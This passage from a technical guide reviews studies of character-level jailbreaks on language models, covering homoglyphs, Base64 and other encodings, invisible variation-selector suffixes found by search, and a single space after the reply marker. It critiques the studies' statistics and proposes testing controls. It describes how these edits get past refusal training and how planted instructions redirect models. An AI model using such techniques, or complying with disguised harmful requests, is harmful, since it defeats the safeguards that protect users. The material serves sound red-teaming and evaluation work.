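which gives 10 points, plus or minus 5.7. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give plus or minus 7.8 from the same data. The paired interval is narrower because the difficulty of each question cancels out. If the test includes several versions of each prompt, the formula makes the interval too narrow, and the tester should resample whole prompts instead of single answers.

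A tester who tries fifteen edits and reports the most damaging one is likely to overstate its effect, because that edit may have ranked first partly by chance. Testing it again on fresh prompts gives a fairer estimate.

### What repeated tries do

An average over single attempts understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

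1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds on 5% of tries has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries and a 92% chance in fifty. If it succeeds on 1% of tries, the chance in fifty is 39%.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that tries are independent. A 5% average can mean that every prompt has a 5% chance on each try, or that one prompt in twenty always works and the others never do. In the second case, fifty tries at each prompt still succeed for only 5% of the prompts. Real models fall between these cases, and resending an identical prompt at a low temperature usually returns the same answer. The formula is therefore best for showing that a low success rate per try can still be unsafe. To measure the actual risk, the tester tries each prompt fifty times and reports both the share of prompts with at least one success and the success rate per try. The clean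 prompts need the same number of tries because they can also succeed eventually.

### A worked case: seven models, four families of edits

Sarabamoun's 2025 study, whose four families of attack appeared earlier, is the broadest of its kind on open-weight models and is useful to check against this procedure. The table below comes from the version of 21 August 2025, which reports over 2,800 attack attempts, while the abstract of the November version reports over 4,000.

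The study used ten prompts that ask for hate speech, harmful instructions, private information or other content that a model should withhold. Scripts rewrote each prompt with each of the fifteen subtypes, in up to five variants. The study tested the rewritten prompts on seven models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.1 and with replies limited to 512 tokens. An attempt counted as successful if the reply violated the model's content policy or followed the attacker's instructions despite a safety constraint. Most replies were classified using keyword rules, toxicity scores and pattern matching, and a person reviewed borderline ones.

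The four family columns and the average show the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The bottom row and the last column are not in the paper and were calculated from the published numbers.

| Model | Unicode control | Homoglyph | Structural | Encoding | Average | Published 95% interval | Interval at 50 attempts per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi3:3.8b | 52 | 42 | 44 | 94 | 58.0 | 54.2–61.8 | 51.8–64.2 |
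| mistral:7b | 76 | 92 | 84 | 90 | 85.5 | 82.1–88.9 | 80.7–90.3 |
| deepseek-r1:7b | 84 | 80 | 70 | 78 | 78.0 | 74.3–81.7 | 72.3–83.7 |
| deepseek-r1:8b | 28 | 26 | 66 | 40 | 40.0 | 36.4–43.6 | 33.6–46.4 |
| deepseek-r1:14b | 82 | 86 | 86 | 60 | 78.5 | 74.8–82.2 | 73.0–84.0 |
| deepseek-r1:32b | 56 | 56 | 72 | 72 | 64.0 | 60.2–67.8 | 57.4–70.6 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 4 | 10 | 32 | 28 | 18.5 | 15.1–21.9 | 13.4–23.6 |
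| Mean of the models | 54.6 | 56.0 | 64.9 | 66.0 | 60.4 | | |

Sarabamoun draws three main conclusions. Encodings are the most effective family. A model's size does not predict its robustness, which depends mainly on architecture and training. OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b probably has thorough defences against character-level attacks, since its average was 18.5%, compared with 85.5% for mistral:7b.

### The missing baseline

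The paper reports no results for the ten prompts in plain text, so the last of those conclusions can't be checked. Suppose that Mistral's model complies with 70% of the plain requests and OpenAI's with 2%. The edits would then add 15.5 percentage points for Mistral and 16.5 for OpenAI, so OpenAI's model, which has the best score in the table, would be slightly more sensitive to them. These baselines are invented, but a high baseline is plausible for some models, since Zhu and colleagues found that four other open-weight models complied with 28% of plain unsafe requests on average.

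Separate evidence also suggests that gpt-oss-20b is generally good at refusing harmful requests. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) examined the model with a tool that searches its likely replies for harmful ones, and reports strong robustness to standard harmful prompts in Harmony, the conversation layout that OpenAI designed for the model. A model that refuses most plain requests will probably also refuse many edited ones, as long as it can read them, so it can get a low score in this table without any special defence against odd characters.

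The missing baseline affects the other models too. For example, the table doesn't show how much of Mistral's 92% on homoglyphs is due to the homoglyphs. The abstract also says that encodings significantly outperform traditional jailbreaks based on wording, but the paper reports no results for such jailbreaks either.

### How far the keyword scoring reaches

The paper doesn't report its keywords, how many replies a person reviewed, or how often the reviewer overruled the program. It acknowledges that the scoring relies mainly on automatic rules and that a fuller human evaluation would strengthen the results. Finding a key phrase in a reply doesn't establish that the reply answers the request.

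Phi-3 Mini, the smallest model in the study, did not properly understand the question in any of the letter styles that Daniel and Pal tested. Those styles included full-width and mathematical letters, which are also two of Sarabamoun's four homoglyph subtypes. A reply about a Chinese university, like one that Daniel and Pal received, neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The model's 94% on encodings may also include such replies, since it would otherwise have to decode Base64 and hexadecimal reliably. Daniel and Pal did not test encodings, so this remains a suspicion, which a few encoded trivia questions would have settled.

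Pattern matching can also misclassify a refusal. If a model correctly decodes a harmful request and repeats it before declining, the repeated words may trigger a rule that looks for harmful content.

The 512-token limit also creates a problem for the four DeepSeek models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Long reasoning can use up the limit and cut off the reply before a refusal appears. Sarabamoun scored final outputs but does not report how many replies were cut off or how the rules classified them. A replication should raise the limit and count truncated replies separately.

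### Checking the numbers

The calculations that follow are arithmetic on the published figures.

Encodings average 66.0% across the seven models, barely ahead of structural edits such as reordered letters, which average 64.9%. With fifty attempts per cell, a difference of 1.1 points is far too small to distinguish from chance. The lead also depends on Phi-3 Mini. Without that model, the mean for encodings falls to 61.3% and the mean for structural edits rises to 68.3%. Phi-3 Mini is also the only model for which encodings are the most effective family.

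The family figures don't fit the figures for their subtypes. Across the models, the paper gives a range of 45–65% for the structural subtypes and names reordering as the most effective, at 64.9%. But the whole structural column also averages 64.9%, which would be possible only if every subtype had the same rate, and the stated range rules that out. The homoglyph figures have a smaller discrepancy. The paper gives them a range of 42.1–58.7%. If those are the lowest and highest of the four subtypes, and each subtype had the same number of attempts, the family mean could be at most 54.6%, but the column averages 56.0%. Some cells may cover only part of their family, or the subtype figures may come from a different run, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

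Of the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, only mistral:7b averages above 80%, although the abstract describes several as exceeding that figure. The 7B and 14B DeepSeek models average 78.0% and 78.5%, and pass 80% only in particular families.

The reported percentages also fit a total of 1,400 attempts better than the stated 2,800. All 28 family cells are even whole percentages, as they would be with fifty attempts per cell, where each success adds two points. Ten prompts in five variants make exactly fifty attempts, and 28 cells of fifty make 1,400. A total of 2,800 would mean about a hundred attempts per cell, and about half the percentages should then be odd. The chance of seeing no odd percentages in 28 cells would be around one in 270 million.

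With fifty attempts per cell, the intervals would extend 4.8 to 6.6 points on either side of the average, as in the last column of the table, compared with 3.4 to 3.8 in the paper. Even with a hundred per cell, they would extend up to 4.6 points. Sarabamoun calculated the published intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the recorded attempts and measuring how much the result varies. The rates for individual cells are much less certain than the averages. For example, a 4% rate for gpt-oss:20b on Unicode control characters would mean two successes in fifty attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

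These intervals all assume independent attempts, but each cell reuses the same ten prompts. If the variants of a prompt always succeeded or failed together, fifty attempts would give no more information than ten, and the interval for a cell at 50% would extend about 31 points on either side.

The large differences remain despite these limitations. Sampling error cannot plausibly account for the gap between 18.5% and 85.5%, although a clean baseline might change its explanation. The smaller differences are too uncertain to support a ranking. For example, Mistral's lead of 7.0 points over the 14B DeepSeek model has a margin of error of 7.3 points at fifty attempts per cell.

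The best result also looks less reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker with an 18.5% success rate per try would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. The study tried each prompt up to five times, so it could have reported how often at least one try succeeded, but it averages over attempts.

### Which models were these?

Sarabamoun infers, largely from the DeepSeek models, that training matters more than size. The 8B version scored 40.0%, much better than the 7B, 14B and 32B versions. These four are existing models from other developers, which DeepSeek trained further on output from its large R1 model, rather than one model family in four sizes.

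The model names in the table are in the format used by Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, so the study probably used Ollama's builds. Ollama's page for DeepSeek-R1 lists the 7B, 14B and 32B versions as built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The 8B version is built on the newer Qwen3 and comes from a later edition of R1, published in May 2025.

The label has not always referred to the same model. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that the 8B model in the original January release was built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and that Ollama added the Qwen3-based one under the existing "deepseek-r1" label. LM Studio's download page for the newer model, *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025), is dated 29 May 2025, almost three months before the study. An up-to-date download in August would therefore have been the Qwen3 version, but an older copy already on the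 computer could have been the Llama one. Either way, the 8B model differs from the other three in base model as well as size.

Without the 8B model, the remaining three score 78.0%, 78.5% and 64.0%, from smallest to largest. The two smaller models seem no different from each other and the largest seems somewhat better, so these scores don't seem to prove that size is irrelevant. The comparison is imperfect because Willison lists the 7B model's base as Qwen 2.5 Math, a version for mathematics, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

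Models of similar size can differ greatly, so parameter count alone is not a sound basis for choosing one. The study didn't vary either training or architecture on its own, so it can't show that either is decisive.

A tag such as "deepseek-r1:8b" can later point to a different build, so a tester should record the date and the short code Ollama displays, which is derived from the build's contents. The tester should also record the precision of the stored parameters. The 8B build on Ollama's page stores them at roughly four bits each to save memory, and it may behave differently from the full-precision release.

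### Transfer between models

An attack transfers when an input that works on one model also works on another. This matters to a tester because an attacker could develop an input on a model at home and then use it against a service. For each pair of models, Sarabamoun calculated the correlation between their patterns of successes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average was 0.43 overall, 0.72 for encodings and 0.28 for structural edits.

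The paper concludes from this correlation that checks on encoded input are either weak in all models or strong in all of them, while defences against structural edits vary considerably. The table doesn't support that. Success rates run from 28% to 94% for encodings and from 32% to 86% for structural edits. Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest gives a spread of 66 points for encodings and 54 for structural edits, the smallest of the four families. The same prompts can be relatively hard for two models even if one fails three times as often as the other, so a correlation doesn't show how often either model fails.

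High correlations can also arise without any attack transferring. If two of the ten prompts are mild enough that most models would answer them unencoded, they will also succeed on most models when encoded, which will raise the correlation. The paper does not state whether the correlations are computed over individual attempts, prompts or subtypes, which would affect how much a few easy prompts could influence the result.

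A more direct measure is the share of inputs that work on model A and also work on model B, out of all those that work on A. Suppose 60 of 100 edited prompts succeed on each model. If the successes were unrelated, about 36 prompts would succeed on both. If 50 do, then 83% of the inputs that work on A also work on B, compared with 60% of all inputs, and the 23-point difference is the useful number for an attacker. As before, the tester has to leave out or subtract prompts that succeed on B in plain text.

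The correlation of 0.72 for Base64 also does not show whether a suffix found on one model will work on another. The encodings and look-alikes in this study are fixed rewritings, not adapted to any particular model, so there is no special reason for them to work on only one. Gradient search fits a suffix to the model it is run on, and the recent suffixes described earlier rarely worked on commercial models.

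### Lost accuracy on computer-science problems

An edit can affect more than refusals. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* tried to make chat models answer homework incorrectly, using 69 text-only questions from a university discrete mathematics course. The full experiment covered two closed models, ChatGPT and Gemini, but its design raises questions that apply equally to open-weight models.

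Look-alike characters had little effect on their own, since the models could still answer a well-known question when nearly every character had been replaced. The researchers therefore first altered a question slightly, for instance by asking about the product of 7x and y instead of x and y. They then replaced the "7" with a version that people could read but the model could not name. ChatGPT ignored the character and gave the textbook proof for x and y.

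The paper reports that the attack worked on every question. It took an average of 1.54 attempts on ChatGPT, with a maximum of 5, and 1.67 on Gemini, with a maximum of 12. These averages work out to a success rate per attempt of about 65% on ChatGPT and 60% on Gemini. The successful versions had about three replaced characters on average.

More look-alikes were sometimes less effective, which is another reason to test several rates of replacement. One problem used a look-alike for 7 in the numerators of a sum of fractions. When the character appeared four times, ChatGPT read it as π, factored it out and solved the rest of the problem as usual. When it appeared once, ChatGPT read it as 1 and solved a different sum.

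The results show that these models can answer the wrong question because of a character that a student would read without trouble, but not how much the characters reduce accuracy. The paper reports no accuracy for the original questions or, more importantly, for the altered questions written in ordinary characters. That second control is essential because the researchers found that models drift back to the textbook version of a problem even in plain text. When they deleted the word "rational" from a familiar question, the models put it back and answered the original. A model might therefore have overlooked an ordinary 7 as well. For both models, the smallest recorded number of replaced characters is zero, which suggests that at least one question needed no look-alike.

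The scoring rule is also debatable. In the 7x example, the statement is true with or without the 7, and the proof hardly changes. The paper counts the answer as incorrect, but a marker might well give it most of the points. The jug puzzle is a clearer case. When a look-alike of "6" replaced the "8" in the jug's size, Gemini still started from an 8-gallon jug, although a person would read the number as 6.

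A stronger version of the experiment would give each model the original question, the altered question in ordinary characters, and the altered question with the look-alike. The difference in results between the last two is the effect of the look-alike. All three should get the same number of attempts, because searching for a look-alike that works also gives the model more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

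### Tests on newer open-weight models

All seven models in Sarabamoun's table date from August 2025 or earlier, so a newer release needs its own test. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), researchers at Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, tested eight open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that continued over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. The study covers adversarial prompts in general, so its rates can't replace a test of character-level edits.

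Cisco's *how safe are gpt oss safeguard models* reports that attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the model that did best in Sarabamoun's table, succeeded in 14.17% of cases with single messages and 79.59% with longer conversations. About ten independent single-message attempts, each with a 14.17% chance of success, would reach a similar rate, so part of the increase may come from the number of attempts rather than from conversation itself. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a low single-message score as a general property of the model. A character-level test should therefore add a condition in which the tester reads each refusal and adjusts the next edit, with the same number of plain-text follow-ups as a baseline.

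## Finding out why the model's behaviour changed

A fall in accuracy or a rise in compliance shows that an edit changed the model's behaviour, but not why. The cause affects which other inputs are likely to work and which fixes are worth trying. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The edit may break familiar words into rare tokens, put the request in a form that safety training did not cover, or disturb the conversation layout in which the model learnt to refuse. Some invisible characters may act as a suffix optimised against the model by a search. More than one explanation can apply to the same input, so testers need to change one thing at a time.

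### Familiar words break into rare tokens

A model learns about "bank" mostly from text in which the word is a single token. If an edit splits it into "b", "an" and "k", the model has to identify the word from pieces that also occur in thousands of other words. When that fails, the model may misinterpret a question or fail to recognise a request it should refuse.

Researchers can observe part of this process in the model's hidden states. The network processes text in layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every token, which also carries information about the text before it. These vectors are the hidden states. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, compared them in prompts with and without typos. They used 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Their measure is the angle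 θ between the clean vector x and the edited vector x′:

cos θ = (x · x′) / (|x| |x′|)

At the token with the typo, the average angle between the two vectors was 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer. The vectors' length hardly changed, so the distance between them was 73% to 94% of that length (2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle). For comparison, Llama's vectors for different prompts were 34.6° apart on average, but those were measured at a different position, the end of each prompt.

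The shift fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens of the typo. It also rarely changed what the model did. In a separate check, David and colleagues had a judge model compare 594 pairs of replies to clean and edited prompts, including some with a typo in every second word. The judge found that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs. On harmful requests, the decision to refuse changed in 27 of 294 pairs, 12 times towards refusal and 15 times towards compliance. A large shift at one token is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will reply.

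The angles also don't measure what happens when a typo splits a word into more tokens. The researchers chose typos that kept the number of tokens the same, so the angles only show the effect of replacing one token with another.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of edit in four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. They scored how much each edit changed the model's output, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). In GPT-2, replacing 5% of the characters gave a score of 0.544, while replacing 5% of the words gave 0.205. But replacing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵), so this gap doesn't show that character edits are especially harmful. Replacing 30% of words gave 0.569, about the same as the 5% character edit.

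Chan and colleagues also compared GPT-2's hidden states on clean and edited text, layer by layer. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. Random character edits and typos gave the lowest similarity, but these edits can change the number of tokens, so the tenth token may belong to a different word in each version. The researchers warn that the score therefore reflects both this mismatch and real changes inside the model. The effects were only partly consistent across the six models. GPT-2 also has no refusal training, so its results cannot explain why a chat model complies.

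Another study measured refusals directly. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, used the scores that a model gives to possible first words of its reply:

gap = highest score of a refusing word − highest score of an agreeing word

If "Sorry" scores 18 and "Sure" scores 12, the gap is 6 and the model will probably refuse. The researchers used a search to place extra spaces inside the words of 50 harmful requests. In each of five models, the gap became negative for 80–100% of the requests the model would otherwise have refused. The search was designed to lower the gap, so this result shows that the search worked but doesn't show that broken words were the cause. A negative gap didn't always lead to harm. Of 167 such replies from four models, a judge model rated 30 as harmful and 50 as partly harmful, which the paper combines into 48%.

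The controls in this study are more informative. On Qwen3-4B, eight kinds of Unicode edit that added tokens without splitting the important words changed the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for inserted spaces, which did split them. Splitting the important words roughly doubled the effect, at least in this model, but the edits that left them whole still had some effect. Both changes are small compared with the average gaps of 9.0 to 15.7 that the researchers measured in three other chat models.

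The effect also depends on which word is altered. Li and colleagues tried about 520,000 single-letter replacements on four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13–25% moved the gap by more than 1, and those were mostly in words that made the request recognisably harmful. In a further test, they altered one word per prompt and made up to 200 attempts. Altering a harmful word got past refusals more often than altering a neutral one in all six models tested, by 16 to 28 percentage points. That result relies on counting refusal phrases. When a judge model scored the replies, the advantage held in four of the six models.

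To locate the damage in the network, the researchers used activation patching. They ran an edited prompt, replaced the hidden state at one layer with the one from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the gap between the two prompts this closed. The paper concludes that the disruption lies in roughly the last 30% of the layers, but its patching results don't clearly support this. In four of the five models, the layer that contributed most to the recovery came earlier, such as layer 9 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment used 20 prompts per model and had margins of error of 16 to 21 points, so the location remains uncertain.

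David and colleagues also describe *Character-level perturbations amplify LLM jailbreak attacks* (Yu and colleagues, 2026), which altered harmful keywords in requests to four open models. The edits lowered the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, from about 95% to about 80%. Ordinary typos also weakened some of David and colleagues' own probes for malicious prompts. These results suggest that character edits disturb the information a probe uses but leave most of it intact. They don't show that the model's refusals depend on that information.

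### What broken words cannot explain

Models can read broken words surprisingly well if nothing else changes. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version of the study of split-up maths problems described earlier. It compares splitting with inserting invisible characters. The table gives the percentage of school-level maths problems that each of two models solved.

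| Input | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Each word cut at a random point | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Every word cut into single characters | 91.4 | 88.3 |
| A variation selector after every character | 43.4 | 10.0 |

The selectors in the last row also make the tokeniser split the words into single characters. Splitting alone lowers the scores by only 2.7 and 5.3 points, while the selectors lower them by 50.7 and 83.6. Most of the drop must therefore come from the added characters, or from their combination with the splitting.

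Two further results suggest that the model has trouble ignoring the noise. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when every inserted selector was the same, but 2.2% when the selectors came from the full set of 256. Adding background text with no useful information before each problem barely affected the model on clean text. With a selector after every character, the longest background text reduced accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%.

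Splitting a text into more tokens can even help the model read it. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character instead, accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two "A"s after every character. The tokeniser had merged many of the single "A"s with neighbouring letters, so real letters and noise shared a token. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, accuracy was no longer lower with one "A" than with two. A token count alone can therefore mislead a tester, because a text with fewer tokens can be harder for the model to read.

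A tester can use four versions of each trivia question to find out whether the model's behaviour changed because words were split into smaller tokens or because characters were added. The first version is plain. The second has the same characters split into smaller tokens, which requires an open-weight model that accepts token IDs. The third has zero-width spaces between words, and the fourth has the same number inside words. The tester checks with the tokeniser that the third version leaves the words whole and that the fourth splits them in the same places as the second.

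In an invented example, a model answers 180 of 200 plain questions correctly, 174 with split words, 170 with zero-width spaces between words and 120 with zero-width spaces inside them. Splitting words reduces the number of correct answers by 6 and adding the characters reduces it by 10, so doing both would reduce it by 16 if the effects added up. The drop is 60, so the other 44 come from the combination. A tester who compared only the plain questions with those that had zero-width spaces inside words might wrongly attribute the whole drop to broken words.

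### Safety training covers fewer forms of text

Geh and colleagues attributed their results with unusual token splits to the narrow coverage of refusal training. The same explanation could apply to any form of text that a model can read but in which it has not learnt to refuse. Wei and colleagues (2023) called this mismatched generalisation.

This explanation fits encodings best, because a capable model can decode a request that contains none of its original words. Encodings had the highest average success rate in Sarabamoun's study, by a small margin. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) note in *Broken-Token* that encodings also create the gap between filter and model described earlier.

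Gaps in refusal training and broken words overlap as explanations, since a broken word may be exactly the form that the training missed. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) studied respellings that keep the sound of a word, as in text messages. The respellings split safety-relevant words into harmless-looking pieces and reduced the words' estimated influence on the output. The two explanations differ on whether the model still understands the request. If it does, misreading cannot explain its failure to refuse.

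Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets for the missing forms and found no prompts deliberately disguised with inserted spaces, mixed capitals or leetspeak. The search could have missed some, since it caught every test prompt with ten or more inserted spaces but only 30% of those with three. The developers of the tested models may also have used other data that outsiders cannot inspect.

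The same paper compares three chat models with their base versions, which have not yet had chat or safety training. The average gap between refusing and agreeing words was 1.6 to 2.6 in the base models and 9.0 to 15.7 in the chat models. This shows that later training creates most of the tendency to refuse. The paper also takes it as evidence against the idea that rare tokens themselves weaken the refusal signal, but that goes too far, because rare tokens could still stop the model from detecting what it should refuse.

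To test understanding directly, the researchers asked five models to identify 20 safety-related words that had been broken into pieces. Qwen2.5-7B identified 60% of them. The other four models identified fewer than half, with Gemma-3-4B lowest at 30%. The test sentence gave no clues to the words' meaning, so a full request would probably make them easier to recognise. Even so, the results don't show that these models usually understand the broken words in requests they fail to refuse.

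Missing examples may not be the whole problem, because adding them did not restore refusals without other changes. Li and colleagues retrained the five models on altered harmful requests paired with refusals. Attacks became less successful on three of them, but those three also refused more harmless requests. They seem to have become more reluctant to answer in general instead of learning to recognise the altered requests. The retraining method adjusted few parameters, so a more thorough one might work better.

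Mismatched generalisation doesn't explain why invisible characters make models fail at maths, where there is nothing to refuse. Where refusal is involved, it can explain almost any result after the fact. If a model complies with a request written in Base64, its refusal training presumably lacked Base64, and if it refuses, the training presumably included some. A useful test therefore needs a prediction the tester can check.

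One such prediction can be tested by asking the model to write out the plain text before responding. The tester first confirms that the model can answer harmless questions in the chosen notation, then sends requests that it normally refuses in the same notation, once with the instruction to write the text out and once without. If the model reads the notation well but refuses only after writing the text out, mismatched generalisation is the better explanation. The tester must check reading first because writing the text out also helps the model read it. In Zhuo and colleagues' maths test, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with one selector per character rose from 43.4% to 66.0% when they told it to remove the noise, and to 78.8% when they also showed it an example.

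Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the number of successful attacks fell from 11 to 3 out of 200 requests (5.5% to 1.5%). They attribute this to the model reconstructing the meaning of a request before deciding whether to refuse. With so few successful attacks, the size of the effect is uncertain, and reasoning may also make a model more careful about plain requests.

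Comparing models of different sizes is another test. If the problem is poor reading, larger models should generally cope better. Zhuo and colleagues broadly found this in the Qwen3 family, where accuracy with one selector per character rose from 0.5% for the smallest model to 53.6% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The trend was uneven, with the 14-billion-parameter model scoring 11.7% and the 4-billion one 15.1%. If the problem is instead mismatched generalisation, the smallest models should fail to decode encoded harmful requests, while larger ones should decode them and comply, unless their refusal training also covers encodings.

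### The edit disturbs the layout in which the model learnt to refuse

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests within a fixed conversation layout, and a tiny change to that layout can greatly affect whether they refuse. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered this through an error in another experiment. They added one space after the marker that opens the model's reply and tested 100 harmful requests on 14 open models. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with.

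| Model | Without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| Llama-7B | 1 | 92 |
| Guanaco-13B | 12 | 93 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 72 |
| Guanaco-7B | 36 | 100 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22 | 79 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0 | 37 |
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 |
| MPT-7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the models went from complying with fewer than half of the requests to more than half. The researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. They checked 80 replies by hand and found this rule correct for 74. This error rate could explain MPT's rise of 6 points, but not the largest increases.

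Lin and colleagues trace the effect to the way tokenisers handle spaces. A tokeniser normally joins a space to the word after it, so " bank" becomes one token and a space rarely stands alone. In 10,000 samples of web text, a number followed the lone space in at least 96% of cases for five of six tokenisers, and in 53% for Falcon's. A lone space at the start of a reply may therefore lead the model to write a number and begin a numbered list, which is more likely to be an answer than a refusal.

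The replies support this account for some models, but lists are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without the added space, none of the nine smaller models examined started a reply with a number. With it, Guanaco did so for 98% of requests, Mistral for 97% and Vicuna for 82%. The other four affected small models still didn't start with numbers. Llama always began with another space, so a number could have come next, but ChatGLM still began mostly with letters, even though its compliance rose from 8% to 62%.

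A changed opening doesn't always lead to compliance either. For Vicuna and MPT, the researchers found especially little overlap between the most likely first tokens with and without the space. With the space, Vicuna complied with every request, while MPT complied with only 21%.

Retraining provides stronger evidence that the layout matters. Llama-2 resisted the added space even though Vicuna and Guanaco use the same tokeniser. Llama-2 begins every reply with a space when none has been added, so Lin and colleagues suspected that its training had taught it to continue normally after one. They retrained two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 instruction examples, putting a space token in front of the examples for one copy only. When attacked with the added space, that copy complied with 23% of harmful requests and the other with 99%. Other punctuation marks still got past the refusals of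 the copy trained with the space.

The added space also left other abilities largely intact. Mistral-7B did only slightly worse on maths problems, so trouble reading can't explain its much higher compliance.

A person typing into a chat window normally can't put a character after the reply marker, but some programming interfaces allow it by letting the caller supply the beginning of the reply. Lin and colleagues used such interfaces to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two commercial models that are now several generations old. Adding a space didn't raise compliance in either model. Adding the digit "1" raised it from 0% to 28% in Claude and from 19% to 58% in GPT-3.5, which fits the explanation based on lists.

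A disturbed layout can explain the effects of edits close to the reply and of the forged special tokens described earlier. It doesn't explain why a look-alike character in the middle of a question has an effect, or why Geh and colleagues could weaken refusals by changing only how the request itself was split into tokens.

A tester can check this explanation by placing one extra space in the middle of the request, then at its end, then after the reply marker, and running trivia questions with the same three placements. If the space affects refusals only when it follows the reply marker, and trivia accuracy stays the same, the layout is the likely cause. The tester should also compare the complete token sequence with the developer's published layout, because a stray space from the testing software could make a model look unsafe before anyone attacks it.

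### Invisible characters act as a searched-for suffix

An attacker can search for a long string of invisible characters that makes an agreeable reply more likely. Such a string can work like the suffixes described earlier, which were found using gradients.

Variation selectors limit such a search, because each one always produces the same few tokens. In tokenisers that use one token per byte, the first two tokens are the same for 240 of the 256 selectors, so only the last two vary. Searches over them still succeeded. Gao and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on four models and counted an attack as successful only if a judge model gave the reply the highest possible score for harm. They also tested 50 prompts in which a user asked for the sentiment of a text, but which contained a visible planted instruction to check for spam instead. The figures are percentages of prompts on which the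 attack succeeded.

| Model | Harmful requests: no suffix | Random suffix | Searched suffix | Planted task: no suffix | Random suffix | Searched suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0 | 16 | 100 | 0 | 56 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 28 | 100 | 12 | 38 | 100 |

The comparison between random and searched suffixes is the main evidence for this explanation. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the random suffixes never worked and the searched ones worked on 80% of requests. Each suffix had 1,200 selectors, or roughly 3,400 tokens. Both kinds add about the same number of rare tokens, so neither length nor rarity can explain the difference, and the choice and order of selectors must matter.

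The results on the planted task are harder to interpret because the search favoured replies that began with "Spam", which look like the planted task whether or not the model has checked the text for spam. Including ordinary messages among the texts would show whether the model can still answer "not spam". The random suffixes brought Vicuna from 0% to 56% without any search, so some of the effect on that model may come from added noise or added distance between the instructions and the reply.

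Chan and colleagues found a similar difference between chosen and random edits in visible text. They used gradients to choose replacement tokens that made a passage harder to predict, and compared them with random replacements in the same positions. The chosen tokens changed the output more in all six models. Those models were only predicting text, so the experiment supports the idea that a search finds unusually disruptive tokens, but not the claim about refusals.

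Gao and colleagues also tried to show how their suffixes work. They estimated how much each token pushed the model towards "Sure" or "Sorry" as its first word. In the one example they present, the harmful phrase had the most influence in the plain request, but the invisible suffix did once it was added. This fits the idea that the suffix draws the model's attention away from the request, but one example can't show how common the pattern is.

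The second analysis compares the vectors of plain requests with those of requests that end in a suffix found by search. On a two-dimensional plot, the two groups form separate clusters in all four models. But adding hundreds of unusual characters would probably separate the groups even if the suffix had no effect on refusals. A more useful plot would include random suffixes of the same length. If successful and unsuccessful suffixes fell into the same cluster, their separation from plain requests would not explain why the attack works.

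A search can't explain why fixed rewritings such as Base64 work, or why random invisible characters sometimes do. A tester who finds that either of these changes a model's answers should consider the other explanations first.

Someone with a working suffix can shuffle its characters to test whether their order matters. Shuffling keeps the length and the exact set of selectors but destroys the order that the search found. The tester compares the original with several shuffled copies on a harmless task, such as sentiment labelling, and runs the prompts without a suffix as a baseline. If only the original changes the labels, the effect depends on the order. If the shuffled copies work just as well, the search added little, and the tester can try shorter or more uniform strings to see whether the effect depends on the amount or the variety of noise.

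## Testing agents that read web pages, files and tool output

An agent can pick up hidden characters from web pages, source code, calendar entries and the output of other programs. Testing a chat model isn't enough to show whether those characters will change what an agent does, because the text passes through more software before it reaches the agent's model, and that model can take more actions in response.

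### Four conditions for carry-over

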